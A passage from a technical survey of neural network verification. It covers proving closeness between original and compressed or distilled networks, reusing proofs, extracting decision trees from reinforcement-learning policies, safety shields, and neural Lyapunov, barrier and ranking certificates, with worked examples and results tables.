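The difference between the products is the existing difference, scaled by the copy's weight, plus the effect of changing the weight. Both terms are small if compression has changed little. The other rule is that a ReLU never moves two numbers further apart:

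$$|\max(0,z') - \max(0,z)| \le |z' - z|$$

If the original network computes $0.9 \cdot \max(0,\,2.1x)$ for $x$ between −1 and 1, rounding both weights to whole numbers gives the copy $\max(0,\,2x)$. The table gives the range of the copy's output minus the original's.

| Stage | Subtracting separate ranges | Tracking the difference | True difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the ReLU | [−4.1, 4.1] | [−0.1, 0.1] | [−0.1, 0.1] |
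| After the ReLU | [−2.1, 2] | [−0.1, 0.1] | [−0.1, 0] |
| Output | [−1.89, 2] | [−0.1, 0.31] | [0, 0.11] |

In the last row, the existing difference of at most 0.1 stays the same size because the copy's weight is 1. The weight change of 0.1 adds at most $0.1 \times 2.1 = 0.21$. Tracking therefore proves $\varepsilon = 0.31$, while subtraction proves only $\varepsilon = 2$. The published algorithm still gives an upper limit of 2 after the ReLU in this example. A footnote states the tighter limit, which Paulsen and colleagues had not yet proved when they submitted the paper.

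An extreme test is to compare a network with itself. Every tracked difference is zero, so ReluDiff proves agreement in less than a second. Paulsen and colleagues also tried two verifiers designed for single networks, ReluVal and DeepPoly, by joining the two copies into one network that outputs their difference. ReluVal ran for several hours without finishing. DeepPoly could not prove agreement, and more time would not have helped because it never splits the problem.

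When the bound is too loose, ReluDiff tests some inputs for a real disagreement and then splits an input range. It chooses which input to split based on the difference between the networks, not on their outputs. In one of the paper's examples, the two networks treat the first input almost identically and differ mainly in their weights for the second, so ReluDiff splits the second. ReluVal would split the first, because the output depends most on it.

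Paulsen and Wang (2020), in *NeuroDiff*, tightened the rule for unstable ReLUs. If the difference $\Delta$ before the ReLU lies between $l$ and $u$, with $l < 0 < u$, then the difference after it satisfies

$$\frac{-l\,(\Delta - u)}{u - l} \;\le\; \max(0, z+\Delta) - \max(0,z) \;\le\; \frac{u\,(\Delta - l)}{u - l}$$

In the rounding example, these limits are $\tfrac{1}{2}(\Delta - 0.1)$ and $\tfrac{1}{2}(\Delta + 0.1)$, which are 0.1 apart, compared with 0.2 for constant limits. They also depend on the input, since $\Delta = -0.1x$. Together with the triangle's upper line for the original neuron, they lower the output's upper limit from 0.31 to 0.21.

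NeuroDiff also names the differences for some unstable neurons, such as $x_3$, and carries those names through later layers. If one path adds $x_3$ and another subtracts part of it, much of the uncertainty cancels. On a network with two inputs and two hidden layers, subtracting separate bounds gave a range from −21.83 to 21.12. ReluDiff narrowed the range to −3.11 to 2.56, the sloped limits to −1.97 to 1.42, and the named differences to −1.65 to 1.18.

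### Sixteen-bit copies of 49 networks

The ReluDiff experiments used 45 ACAS Xu networks, three MNIST digit classifiers and one network that uses smartphone sensor data to recognize activities such as walking. Each copy had the same neurons as the original but stored each weight in 16 bits instead of 32. Each problem consisted of one network, one region of inputs and one value of $\varepsilon$, and had a time limit of 30 minutes.

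| Problems | $\varepsilon$ | Number | ReluDiff | ReluVal | DeepPoly |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 0.05 | 142 | 123 | 69 | 8 |
| MNIST, all pixels change slightly | 1 | 300 | 222 | 47 | 34 |
| MNIST, three pixels change freely | 1 | 300 | 300 | 297 | 280 |
| Smartphone activities | 0.25 | 100 | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | | 842 | 745 | 413 | 322 |

ReluDiff's speedup over ReluVal varied widely. For the input region of ACAS Xu property 4, ReluDiff finished all 42 networks in 47 seconds, while ReluVal needed more than six hours and still left eight undecided. ReluVal checked over 66 million pieces of the input region, compared with about 66,000 for ReluDiff. For the region shared by properties 1 and 2, however, ReluDiff was only 1.7 times as fast. On the largest MNIST network, which has 4,096 hidden neurons, it proved only 22 of the 100 problems when every pixel could change.

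NeuroDiff was up to 1,000 times as fast as ReluDiff on the same 49 networks, and its bounds were up to five times as tight. These comparisons date from 2020, and the rival verifiers predate the GPU-based tools that now lead the yearly competition.

The proofs are also weaker than the margin argument requires. ReluDiff bounded only the target label's score, but guaranteeing the label also requires bounds on the other scores. If $\varepsilon = 1$ held for all ten MNIST scores, which typically range from −10 to 10, the original network would still need a margin above 2 to guarantee that its copy chooses the same label.

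ReluDiff rounds its calculations outwards, so its rounding errors cannot make a bound too tight. However, the proof covers only exact arithmetic with 16-bit weights, so $\varepsilon$ does not include the errors added by a device that also rounds every intermediate result to 16 bits.

Comparing two networks neuron by neuron requires every neuron to have a counterpart in the other network. A pruned network can be compared with the original this way because Paulsen and Wang treat a removed connection as a weight of zero and a removed neuron as one whose incoming weights are all zero. A student network with its own, smaller layers lacks these counterparts.

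### From 4.2 million parameters to 67,000

In 2025, Mathiesen and colleagues used the method they had developed for neural abstractions to compare two networks of different sizes. Both networks predict the Lorenz system, a standard example of chaos with three variables, 0.02 time units ahead. They trained the larger one, which has five hidden layers of 1,024 neurons, on simulated runs. They then trained a student with five hidden layers of 128 neurons to reproduce the large network's outputs, without showing it the runs or the equations. The student has 66,947 parameters, 98.4% fewer than the large network's 4,205,571.

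Here the large network replaces the true dynamics. It has no second derivatives, so the tangents used for smooth systems do not work. Instead, CROWN bounds each output of the large network above and below by linear functions on each box of inputs, and Marabou checks the small network against these functions as it did against the tangents. The gap between the linear functions uses up part of $\varepsilon$, so the method has to split boxes until CROWN's bounds are tight enough.

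The proof of $\varepsilon = 0.6$ took 89 hours and 13 minutes on a desktop computer. The method checked 3,504,327 boxes, including those it later split, at an average of about 11 per second. The proof therefore took long because there were many boxes, not because a few were hard to check.

Whether 0.6 is a good bound depends on its use. The region is 60 units wide in each variable, so 0.6 is 1% of the width. But the networks predict only a short step, and the permitted error can be as large as the movement in that step. The first variable $x$ changes at the rate $10(y - x)$, so where $y$ exceeds $x$ by 3, $x$ moves about $30 \times 0.02 = 0.6$ in one step of length 0.02. The problem grows over many steps, because small differences between runs increase quickly in a chaotic system.

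The bound also limits only the difference between the small network and the large one. The large network learned from sample runs, and its own error has no proven bound. If someone proved that the large network was within 0.2 of the true next state, the small network would be within 0.8.

### When closeness is worth proving

Mathiesen and colleagues proved that the small network is close to the large one, but they did not use this to prove any further property of the small network, or verify such a property directly for comparison. Proving a property through the large network requires a proof about its 5,120 hidden neurons and a proof of closeness, for which Marabou has to analyse the small network anyway. Verifying the small network directly requires one proof about 640 neurons, and the resulting guarantee is not weakened by $\varepsilon$.

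Compared with a complete direct method, the indirect route can at most save time. If $m - 2\varepsilon$ is positive, the small network meets the specification, so a complete verifier run directly on that network would eventually prove it.

Proving closeness is useful when the copy must agree with the large network, for example because a company has tested the large network for years or because nobody can write down the right answer for every input. If the two networks' scores are proven to differ by at most $\varepsilon$, the copy chooses the same label wherever the large network's top score leads by more than $2\varepsilon$. This holds even without a proof about the large network, but the copy also inherits the large network's mistakes.

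Closeness can also save time when many specifications have been proved for the large network, because a single $\varepsilon$ serves all of them in the same region. If verifying the small network directly takes 10 minutes per specification, the 89 hours would cover about 535 specifications, so closeness saves time only when there are more than that.

Even then, the old proofs may be too weak. A "holds" result from a verifier shows only that the large network's margin is not negative. Carrying the result over with $\varepsilon = 0.6$ requires proving a margin above 1.2, which the large network may not have.

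### Reusing the cases of an old proof

An old proof can save work in a different way, without a bound on the difference between the networks. A branch-and-bound proof is a tree of cases, and finding good cases takes much of the time. Ugare, Banerjee and colleagues (2023), in *Incremental Verification of Neural Networks*, reuse the tree but recompute the bounds for the changed network. Their tool, IVAN, works as follows:

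1. Verify the original network and save the tree.
2. Remove splits that did little to improve the bounds.
3. Compute the copy's bounds in the final cases of the shortened tree.
4. Split any case that remains undecided, giving preference to neurons whose splits helped before.

The proof is sound because the final cases cover every allowed input, whatever the network's weights. An unsuitable tree only slows the search. The proof applies directly to the copy, so there is no $\varepsilon$ to subtract or margin to find. The original network helps choose where to split, much as a neural network can help choose dual variables.

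In the paper's small example, verifying a network with four ReLUs takes nine bound calculations, one for the whole problem and eight for the cases created by four splits. Verifying the copy from scratch also takes nine. Starting from the old tree takes five, because only the five final cases need bounds. Removing unhelpful splits leaves three final cases, so IVAN does three calculations.

IVAN was on average 2.4 times as fast as verification from scratch on MNIST and CIFAR-10 classifiers, and 3.8 times as fast on the ACAS Xu networks. The largest speedup was 43-fold. Ugare and colleagues also prove that if the weights change by less than a certain amount, verifying either network from scratch produces the same tree. Larger changes, such as those from practical quantization, often leave the trees similar.

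These speedups leave out the time for the original proof. Suppose each network takes 24 minutes to verify from scratch and IVAN reduces the copy's time to 10. If engineers verified the original only to speed up the copy's proof, the two proofs would take 34 minutes, compared with 24 for verifying the copy from scratch. With ten copies, the total would be 124 minutes instead of 240. The method therefore suits networks that engineers update repeatedly or release in several compressed versions.

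IVAN requires both networks to have the same architecture, because a case such as "neuron 17 is active" has no meaning in a network with different neurons. It therefore could not reuse a tree of neuron splits from the large Lorenz network to verify the student. Cases defined only by input ranges would still cover the student's inputs, but splits that work well for the large network may work poorly for the student.

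### Templates and their limits

Some proofs can also share a later part of the calculation. A template is a box of possible neuron values at some hidden layer, together with a proof that the remaining layers give the right label for every point in the box. For a new query, the verifier computes the range of values up to that layer. If the range fits inside the template, the proof is complete without analyzing the remaining layers.

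Suppose the remaining layers compute the right label's lead as $1.7 + h_1 - 1.6\,h_2$, and the template allows $h_1$ from 0 to 2 and $h_2$ from 0 to 1. The lead is then at least 0.1, so a query whose values lie within these ranges needs no further calculation. But if quantization rounds 1.6 to 2, the lead can fall to −0.3, so the old template no longer guarantees that the copy chooses the right label.

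Templates therefore need adjusting before they can help with a compressed network. In *Uncovering the Limits of Proof Sharing for Neural Networks*, Das, Ugare and colleagues (2026) credit "Proof transfer" (Ugare, Singh and Misailovic, 2022) with solving this problem. This earlier method transforms the original network's templates so that they are sound for approximate copies, including copies of convolutional networks.

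The saving has a simple upper limit. If a network has $L$ layers of equal cost, the template is at layer $k$, and a share $\rho$ of the queries fits inside it, the verifier avoids at most

$$\rho \cdot \frac{L - k}{L}$$

of the work. With seven layers, a template at layer 3 and half the queries matching, this is $0.5 \times 4/7$, or 29%, which is a speedup of 1.4. Even if every query matched, the speedup would be only 2.3. Building the templates and comparing queries with them reduces it further.

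Das and colleagues tested how much of the speedup remains in practice. They ran many queries on the same network, allowing a few pixels of an image to change freely, but did not test pruned or quantized copies. The existing template method, which uses one template at each of two fixed layers, made verification up to 1.91 times as fast on some networks. On others, almost no queries matched a template, and verification became up to 14% slower.

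Unstable neurons explain this. A template has to contain the full range of every query it covers, so a neuron that is unstable in any of those queries is also unstable in the template. If 100 queries each have five unstable neurons, the template has only five when the queries share them, but could have 500 when they are all different. A template with 500 is probably too loose to prove the right label. Das and colleagues therefore measured the share of neurons that stay stable across the queries, and it generally rose and fell with the share of queries that matched. High stability did not guarantee matches, though, because the neurons' ranges can still differ.

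Networks trained to be easy to certify generally had more matching queries than networks with ordinary or adversarial training. FastCert, the paper's tool, first tries 200 queries per image, then uses templates only at layers where they seem likely to save time. On an adversarially trained MNIST network, the fixed layers matched 0.5% of queries and slowed verification by about 9%, while FastCert found layers that matched 89% and made verification 1.17 times as fast. Overall, FastCert was 1.13 times as fast as the fixed scheme.

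These results cannot predict the speedup for a compressed copy. But the same limit on unstable neurons applies to a copy's queries, and the change in weights is another source of mismatch.

### Distilled robustness needs its own proof

The methods so far take the student as given. It is also possible to train it with a teacher that resists attacks, in the hope that it learns the same resistance. Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma (2026), in *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation*, do this with a method called AD-CERT. Its loss has two parts:

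$$(1-\alpha)\,\mathrm{KL}\big(P_t(x)\,\|\,P_s(x_{\text{adv}})\big) + \alpha\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{intervals}}$$

The first part compares the teacher's label probabilities $P_t$ on an ordinary image with the student's probabilities $P_s$ on an attacked version of the same image. This part is smallest when the student gives the teacher's answer despite the attack. The second part, which is the only one that involves a sound bound, uses interval bounds to make the student easier to verify.

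AD-CERT does not compress anything, because the teacher and student have the same architecture. Even so, the teacher's robustness did not replace a proof. Melis and colleagues verified the trained students with α,β-CROWN, as they would any other network.

| Dataset, pixel change | Network | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under attack | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.3 | teacher | 99.4% | 93.8% | about 0% |
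| | student | 98.9% | 94.6% | 94.0% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | teacher | 88.7% | 72.4% | about 0% |
| | student | 79.2% | 68.4% | 65.1% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | teacher | 73.6% | 42.0% | about 0% |
| | student | 53.7% | 36.7% | 35.8% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | teacher | 46.8% | 33.2% | about 0% |
| | student | 40.1% | 31.1% | 28.2% |

For each teacher, α,β-CROWN failed to verify any of the first ten images within 1,000 seconds. Ten images are too few to show that none are provable, because if a quarter of all images were, ten failures in a row would still happen about 6% of the time. But transferring a guarantee requires subtracting $2\varepsilon$ from the teacher's proven margin, and no margin was proven for any image tested.

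The teacher's contribution to certified accuracy was also small. An earlier method, MTL-IBP, combines the same interval loss with attacked images and ordinary labels instead of the teacher's probabilities. It reached 64.4% certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 with changes of 2/255, compared with 65.1% for AD-CERT. When Melis and colleagues reduced the interval loss's weight on TinyImageNet, accuracy on clean and attacked images rose. Certified accuracy also rose at first, but then fell sharply.

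They also tried ordinary distillation, in which the student matches the teacher only on unattacked images. The student was about as accurate as the teacher on those images but much less robust. On CIFAR-10 with changes of 2/255, the student's clean accuracy was 89.9% and the teacher's was 88.7%, but under attack the student's accuracy was only 30.7%, compared with 72.4% for the teacher. With changes of 8/255, accuracy under attack was 0.5% for the student and 42.5% for the teacher.

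## Extracting a decision tree from a neural policy

Distillation can also turn a neural policy into a decision tree. A policy is a rule that chooses an action in every state. Here it is a neural network trained by reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error to collect more reward. *A Survey on the Verification of Reinforcement Learning Policies* (2026) notes that proofs about such policies have become harder as the policies have grown. A decision tree is easier to analyse because it only compares state variables with thresholds. The states that reach one leaf form a box, and the tree takes the same action everywhere in it.

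*Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction* (Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama, 2018) introduced VIPER, which trains a decision tree to imitate a neural policy because good trees are hard to learn directly. One of the paper's tests was cart-pole, where a cart has to move to keep a pole upright on top of it. An older method that learns a tree directly scored 104 out of 200 after 200,000 practice runs, while a VIPER tree with three nodes scored 200.

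### How VIPER trains the tree

If a tree is trained only on recorded runs of the teacher, a small mistake can take it to a state that the teacher never visited, for which it has no training data. DAgger, an earlier imitation algorithm, therefore runs the student and labels each state it reaches with the action the teacher would have taken there.

VIPER adds a weight for each state. The teacher's Q-function $Q^*(s,a)$ is the expected total reward for taking action $a$ in state $s$ and following the teacher afterwards. $V^*(s)$ is the expected reward for following the teacher from the start. The weight is the loss from the worst possible action:

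$$w(s) = V^*(s) - \min_a Q^*(s,a)$$

The algorithm then works as follows:

1. Run the teacher several times and record every state with the teacher's action.
2. Draw a training set from all the records so far, choosing each state with a probability proportional to $w(s)$.
3. Train a tree on this set with CART, a standard algorithm for decision trees.
4. Run the new tree, and add the states it visits to the records, each with the action the teacher would have taken.
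5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 a fixed number of times and return the best tree.

If the worst action loses 10 points in one state and 0.1 in another, VIPER samples the first state 100 times as often. The tree therefore uses its limited splits where mistakes lose the most points. On the Atari game Pong, VIPER needed 769 nodes for a perfect score, while DAgger, which does not weight states this way, needed 7,967.

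### The bound on expected cost

Let $J(\pi)$ be the cost of policy $\pi$, defined as minus its expected total reward over $T$ steps, and let $\pi^*$ be the teacher. With $V^*_t$ and $Q^*_t$ as the teacher's values at step $t$, Bastani and colleagues first show that

$$J(\pi) - J(\pi^*) = \sum_{t=0}^{T-1} \mathbb{E}\big[\,V^*_t(s_t) - Q^*_t(s_t, \pi(s_t))\,\big]$$

Each term is the loss from taking the student's action once and then following the teacher. The expectation is over the states $s_t$ that the student visits, so the training data has to include those states.

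The main theorem concerns $N$ rounds of training, which produce the policies $\hat\pi_1, \dots, \hat\pi_N$. With probability at least $1-\delta$, at least one of them, $\hat\pi$, satisfies

$$J(\hat\pi) \le J(\pi^*) + T\varepsilon_N + \tilde O(1)$$

The imitation error $\varepsilon_N$ is the lowest average loss per step that any single policy in the student's class $\Pi$ achieves on the states visited during training:

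$$\varepsilon_N = \min_{\pi \in \Pi} \frac{1}{NT} \sum_{i=1}^{N} \sum_{t=0}^{T-1} \mathbb{E}_{s \sim \hat\pi_i,\,t}\big[\,w_t(s)\,\tilde g(s,\pi)\,\big]$$

Here $s \sim \hat\pi_i, t$ means a state that $\hat\pi_i$ reaches at step $t$, and $w_t(s)$ is the weight defined above for that step. The function $\tilde g$ is nonnegative, convex in the parameters of $\pi$, and at least 1 where $\pi$ disagrees with the teacher. The number $\delta$ is the accepted chance of unlucky training samples. The last term, $\tilde O(1)$, stays below a constant, apart from logarithmic factors, if $N$ grows in proportion to $\ell_{\max}^2 T^2 \log(1/\delta)$, where $\ell_{\max}$ is the largest possible value of $w_t\,\tilde g$.

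The imitation error adds up over the run. With $T = 200$ and $\varepsilon_N = 0.0001$, it contributes 0.02 to the bound. The constant can matter more. If the total loss of a run is at most 1, a constant of 1 makes the bound useless, although more rounds of training reduce the constant.

The theorem does not cover decision trees because its proof requires a convex loss, which they do not have. Bastani and colleagues therefore describe the use of CART as a heuristic.

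### Why a low average excludes no violation

Suppose the theorem did apply, the constant were zero and the teacher never failed. If each run is assigned a value of 1 when it violates the specification and 0 otherwise, the expected value is the probability of a violation. A bound of 0.02 then allows up to 2% of runs to violate the specification. Like a conformal margin, the bound limits how often violations occur without ruling out any particular one. If the teacher fails in 1% of runs, the limit rises to 3%.

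A bound on the average can rule out violations when the possible runs are few and their probabilities are known. With 1,000 equally likely starting states and no randomness afterwards, the failure probability is a multiple of 0.001, so any bound below 0.001 proves that it is zero. Cart-pole has a continuous range of starting states, so the probability of starting in a bad one can be arbitrarily small.

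In *VESPA*, König, Marton and colleagues (2026) trained 21 new cart-pole trees with VIPER and sampled 100 million starting states for each. Twenty of the trees failed within 200 steps from at least one start. One tree with a nearly perfect score failed from only 12 of the 100 million starts. Its estimated failure rate is therefore about 0.00000012, and a test of 1,000 runs would have roughly a 0.01% chance of revealing the problem.

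### Verifying the finished tree

Bastani and colleagues obtained their proofs in a separate step, after training.

| Task | Tree | Property | Tool | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toy Pong | 31 nodes | the paddle never misses the ball | Z3 | counterexample, then a proof after either of two repairs, each in under 5 s |
| Cart-pole, moving right | 3 nodes reach a perfect score | the pole stays up for 10 steps | Z3 | proved in 1.5 s |
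| Atari Pong | 769 nodes | the action stays the same near a given state | linear programs | exact radius for 5 states, 2.9 s each |

Toy Pong has one paddle at the bottom of the screen and walls on the other three sides. The ball needs at most 40 steps to fall from the upper half of the screen and return. Bastani and colleagues wrote the decision tree and the ball's motion over these steps as one formula, then used Z3 to search for a starting state in the upper half from which the ball does not return there. If none exists, the paddle never misses, because the same argument applies after each return.

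The tree had played perfectly in tests, but Z3 found a starting position near the edge of the screen from which the paddle moves back and forth and can miss the ball. Two repairs each led to a proof. One added a node at the top of the tree that chooses a safer action in that region. The other lengthened the paddle from 8 units to 9, so its proof applies to an easier game.

The cart-pole proof is much weaker. It covers 10 of the 200 steps in a full run, and it replaces the cart's motion with a linear approximation whose error nobody bounded. Extending the result to the original equations would require a proven error bound, like the one for neural abstractions.

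Bastani and colleagues had no model of Atari Pong, so they could prove only a local property, that the tree's action stays the same within some radius of a given state. To find the radius, they computed how far the state variables would have to move to reach the box of states covered by each leaf with a different action, and took the smallest distance. Suppose the state is $(1.5,\,2)$ and the nearest such leaf covers $x \ge 2$ and $y \le 1$. Reaching it requires moving $x$ by 0.5 and $y$ by 1, so the action cannot change while both move by less than 1. The radii for the five states they tested ranged from 0.5 to 2.8. Reluplex took between 12 and 649 seconds to find the radius for a neural policy at four of these states, and timed out after an hour on the fifth. The tree was not extracted from that neural policy, so the times compare two kinds of model rather than two versions of the same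 policy.

None of these proofs uses the teacher. The solver receives the tree and, for the properties over time, a model of the environment, so the result would be the same if somebody had written the tree by hand. The teacher only helps to find a tree worth verifying. The proofs also establish nothing about the teacher. The toy Pong counterexample did not make the neural policy lose, but Bastani and colleagues note that they cannot know whether other counterexamples would.

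The choice of teacher can determine whether the extracted tree has the property to be proved. In a second cart-pole task, the goal was stability, meaning the system returns to rest after a small disturbance. The neural policy and its tree both had perfect scores, but neither was stable. Bastani and colleagues therefore switched to a teacher from classical control theory and extracted a three-node tree with a linear formula at each leaf. They proved this tree stable for a small region around the upright position, again using approximate dynamics.

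### Longer runs and larger trees

König and colleagues verify trees over longer runs by following boxes of states. The tree's thresholds cut each box into pieces, and every state in a piece gets the same action. Interval arithmetic then bounds the next states of each piece, but the number of pieces can grow with every step.

They selected six cart-pole policies with nearly perfect scores, three from VIPER and three from SYMPOL, a newer method that trains trees directly by reinforcement learning. All six passed the 10-step check. None could be proved safe for 200 steps, and the proof for one stopped at step 27.

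VESPA, the paper's own method, retrains a tree from states that lead to the verifier's counterexamples. It starts with SYMPOL trees of depth 7 (at most 128 leaves) and uses no neural teacher.

| Task | Before VESPA | After VESPA | After retraining from ordinary starts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cart-pole, mean number of steps proved | 63.8 | at least 92.7 | at least 85.2 |
| Mountain car, runs ending in a full proof | 0 of 60 | 53 of 60 | 46 of 60 |

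On cart-pole, the verifier ran out of memory in 40 of the 48 VESPA runs, and it proved no tree safe for all 200 steps. The average score also fell, from 496 to 423 out of 500. The mountain car is easier to verify because its state has only two variables, position and speed. For this task, a full proof shows that the car reaches the top of the hill within 200 steps from every permitted starting position. Most of the improvement on both tasks occurred even without the counterexamples, so repeated retraining and checking explain much of it.

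Trees can be far larger in grid worlds. In *Formal Verification of Learned Multi-Agent Communication Policies via Decision Tree Distillation*, Farooq and Iqbal (2026) extracted trees with about 1,800 internal nodes from the policies of drones that exchange messages on a 20-by-20 grid. PRISM, a tool that computes the probabilities of events in a probabilistic model, took 52 minutes for five drones and almost four hours for seven. For five drones, it computed a collision probability of 0.3%, below the limit of 1%.

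This figure is an estimate, even for the trees. To keep the model small, Farooq and Iqbal analyse two drones at a time and estimate the behaviour of the others from 1,000 simulated runs. They put the error at up to 0.08 percentage points per pair. Seven drones form 21 pairs, so the total error could reach 1.68 points. They write that the result is still well below the 1% limit, but the error alone could exceed that limit.

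### From the tree back to the network

Farooq and Iqbal also ask what the tree's result implies for the neural policy. If the two disagree on a share $\varepsilon$ of decisions and a run has $H$ steps, they bound the network's failure probability by

$$p_{\text{network}} \le p_{\text{tree}} + H\varepsilon$$

The bound adds $H\varepsilon$ because the tree and the network behave identically until their first disagreement, and the chance of any disagreement in a run of $H$ steps is at most $H\varepsilon$. The extracted trees matched the network in 97.9% of decisions, so with 200 steps the added term is $200 \times 0.021 = 4.2$. A probability can't exceed 1, so the bound gives no information, as the paper acknowledges. For the bound to stay below 1% with $p_{\text{tree}} = 0.3\%$, the tree could disagree in at most 0.0035% of decisions. A margin can absorb the slight score differences of a compressed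 network, but not the tree's disagreements, because a single different action may change the rest of the run.

Farooq and Iqbal therefore simulated the neural policies and observed collisions in 0.2% of runs. The simulation provides evidence about the networks, but it does not require the trees.

*Equivalent and Compact Representations of Neural Network Controllers With Decision Trees* (2023) avoids the problem by converting a neural controller into a tree that computes exactly the same function, so $\varepsilon$ is zero and a proof about the tree also covers the network. The tree then has to reproduce every detail of the network, whereas VIPER can leave out details that have little effect on the reward.

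### A small program that guards a large network

Zhu, Magill and colleagues (2019), in *An Inductive Synthesis Framework for Verifiable Reinforcement Learning*, also extract a small program from a neural policy and verify it, but they keep the network as the controller and use the program as a guard, or shield.

The guard needs an invariant, a set of states that contains every starting state and no unsafe one, and that the system never leaves while the program is in control. At each step, the guard does the following:

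1. Predict the next state under the network's action.
2. If that state is inside the invariant, carry out the network's action.
3. Otherwise, carry out the program's action.

The system stays inside the invariant whether the guard accepts the network's action or uses the program's instead. Suppose the next state is $x + a$, the program chooses $a = -0.5x$, and the invariant is $|x| \le 1$. At $x = 0.8$, the guard accepts a network action of 0.1, which leads to 0.9. It rejects 0.3, which would lead to 1.1, and uses the program's action of −0.4. The argument holds for any network, so nobody has to verify the network.

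Zhu and colleagues tested guards on 15 systems. The networks had between 440 and 1,200 hidden neurons, and each program consisted of one to four linear formulas and the conditions for switching between them. The table shows four of the harder systems, with 1,000 runs of 5,000 steps each. The last two columns give the average number of steps until the system settles.

| System | State variables | Failed runs, no guard | Guard's interventions | Extra running time | Steps, guarded network | Steps, program alone |
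|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | 2 | 60 | 65 | 9.7% | 44 | 59 |
| Cart-pole | 4 | 47 | 1,799 | 5.6% | 681 | 1,913 |
| Platoon of 8 cars | 16 | 40 | 1,080 | 6.1% | 39 | 55 |
| Oscillator with filter | 18 | 371 | 93,703 | 21.3% | 694 | 1,135 |

The guard prevented every failure, and the guarded network settled faster than the program alone. Even on the oscillator, the guard overrode only about 2% of the network's decisions. Zhu and colleagues found that 74% of these interventions prevented an unsafe decision. The rest were unnecessary, because leaving the invariant is not always dangerous.

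Finding the invariant is the main limit on size. Zhu and colleagues express it as a polynomial inequality and let a solver choose the coefficients. For the pendulum, the solver found no invariant of degree 2 within two hours but found one of degree 4 in 23 seconds. For the eight cars, degree 4 took nine minutes and degree 8 timed out.

The guarantee also depends on the model that predicts the next state. Zhu and colleagues approximate the equations of motion in small time steps, and they estimate limits on outside disturbances by fitting a normal distribution to observations. If the real system moves further than the model allows, the guard may accept an unsafe action. A changed environment therefore needs a new guard, but not necessarily a new network. When Zhu and colleagues lengthened the cart-pole's pole by 15 centimetres, computing the new guard took four minutes, while training one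 of the networks in that test took at least 25 minutes.

A guard can also be a decision tree. *Uppaal Coshy* (Brorholt, Høeg-Petersen and colleagues, 2025) divides the states into a fine grid and lists the safe actions for each cell. It then merges neighbouring cells with the same list, which preserves the guard's behaviour exactly. In a task where a player has to keep a ball bouncing, this reduced 1,430,000 cells to 2,972 regions, few enough to store on a device with little memory.

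These guards come without a proof, unlike those of Zhu and colleagues. The tool simulates only a few states from each cell, so it can miss a dangerous transition. Brorholt and colleagues saw no failure in 10,000 test runs with the ball, which puts the failure probability below about 0.05% with 99% confidence. They chose simulation because the tool accepts a wide range of models, for which computing the reachable states exactly is impossible in general. For simpler models, interval bounds on each cell's next states could provide the missing proof.

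## Neural functions that certify a controller or a loop

The guards of Zhu and colleagues depend on an invariant, a set of states that the system never leaves. A function that assigns a number to every state can define such a set as the states whose number is at most zero. Functions of this kind can also prove that a controller brings a system to rest, or that a loop in a program stops. A neural network can represent the function, which then serves as a certificate. A solver only has to check a single step from every state to prove the property for runs of any length.

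### Three kinds of certificate

Let $f$ be the rule that takes each state to the next one. For a loop, one step is one pass through the loop's body.

| Certificate | What it proves | Conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Ranking function $V$ | the loop terminates | $V(s) \ge 0$ in every state, and each pass lowers $V$ by at least 1 |
| Barrier function $B$ | the system never becomes unsafe | $B \le 0$ in every starting state, $B > 0$ in every unsafe state, and $B(x) \le 0$ implies $B(f(x)) \le 0$ |
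| Lyapunov function $V$ | the system returns to its rest state | $V = 0$ at the rest state, $V > 0$ elsewhere, and $V(f(x)) \le (1-\kappa)V(x)$ for a fixed $\kappa$ between 0 and 1 |

Suppose a loop with a ranking function starts in state $s_0$ and has made $k$ passes. Each pass lowered $V$ by at least 1, and $V$ is never negative, so

$$0 \le V(s_k) \le V(s_0) - k$$

Hence $k \le V(s_0)$, and the loop can't make more than $V(s_0)$ passes.

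The one-neuron function $V(x) = \mathrm{ReLU}(x) = \max(0,x)$ proves that the loop "while x > 0: x := x - 1" terminates on integers. $V$ is never negative, and it falls by 1 on each pass because the body runs only when $x$ is at least 1. Starting from $x = 7$, this gives a bound of seven passes, which is exact. The proof requires $V$ to fall by at least some fixed positive amount on each pass. If the loop halved a positive real number instead, $V$ would still fall on every pass and never become negative, but the loop would run forever.

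For a barrier function, the states with $B \le 0$ form an invariant, so no run reaches an unsafe state.

A Lyapunov function $V$ is at most $(1-\kappa)^k V(x_0)$ after $k$ steps, so it shrinks towards zero. The required decrease at each step often holds only near the rest state. For $f(x) = x^3$ and $V(x) = x^2$, the next value of $V$ is $x^6$, which is at most $0.9x^2$ when $|x|$ is at most about 0.97. From $x = 2$, the state moves to 8 and then to 512. A Lyapunov function certifies part of the region of attraction, which is the set of all starting states from which the system returns to rest. In this example, the region is everything strictly between −1 and 1.

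A system that returns to rest can still be unsafe, because it can first move far away. But if $V$ falls everywhere in the set where $V \le c$, the system can't leave that set, and $V - c$ is a barrier function for any unsafe states outside it. *Neural Proofs for Sound Verification and Control of Complex Systems* (2025) treats all such methods as one family, in which a proof rule lists the conditions a certificate has to meet.

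### Training a candidate and checking it

Most methods use the same loop as neural abstractions. *Formal Synthesis of Lyapunov Neural Networks* (2020) had already applied this loop to Lyapunov functions. Training fits the network to sampled states, then a solver searches all states for one that violates a condition of the certificate. Any counterexample is added to the samples, and the loop repeats. If the solver proves that no counterexample exists, the certificate is valid.

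For a ranking function, the training loss on a step from $s$ to $s'$ can be $\max(0,\; V(s') - V(s) + 1)$, which is zero exactly when $V$ falls by at least 1.

A suitable architecture can guarantee some conditions in advance. For example, a sum of ReLU outputs with non-negative weights is never negative, so the solver only has to check that the function decreases. *PolarNet* (2026) introduces an architecture with a single critical point, a place where the function's slope is zero in every direction. This is useful in continuous time, where a Lyapunov function can't decrease at a critical point and so must not have one away from the rest state.

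The solver's check is essential because an unchecked candidate certificate proves nothing, unlike dual variables, which give a valid bound without a check. Suppose a bug makes the loop leave $x$ unchanged when $x$ is 1,000, so that it runs forever from any start of 1,000 or more. $\mathrm{ReLU}(x)$ still falls by 1 at every other positive integer, so its loss is zero on any set of samples that omits 1,000. A solver that searches all integers would still find the exception.

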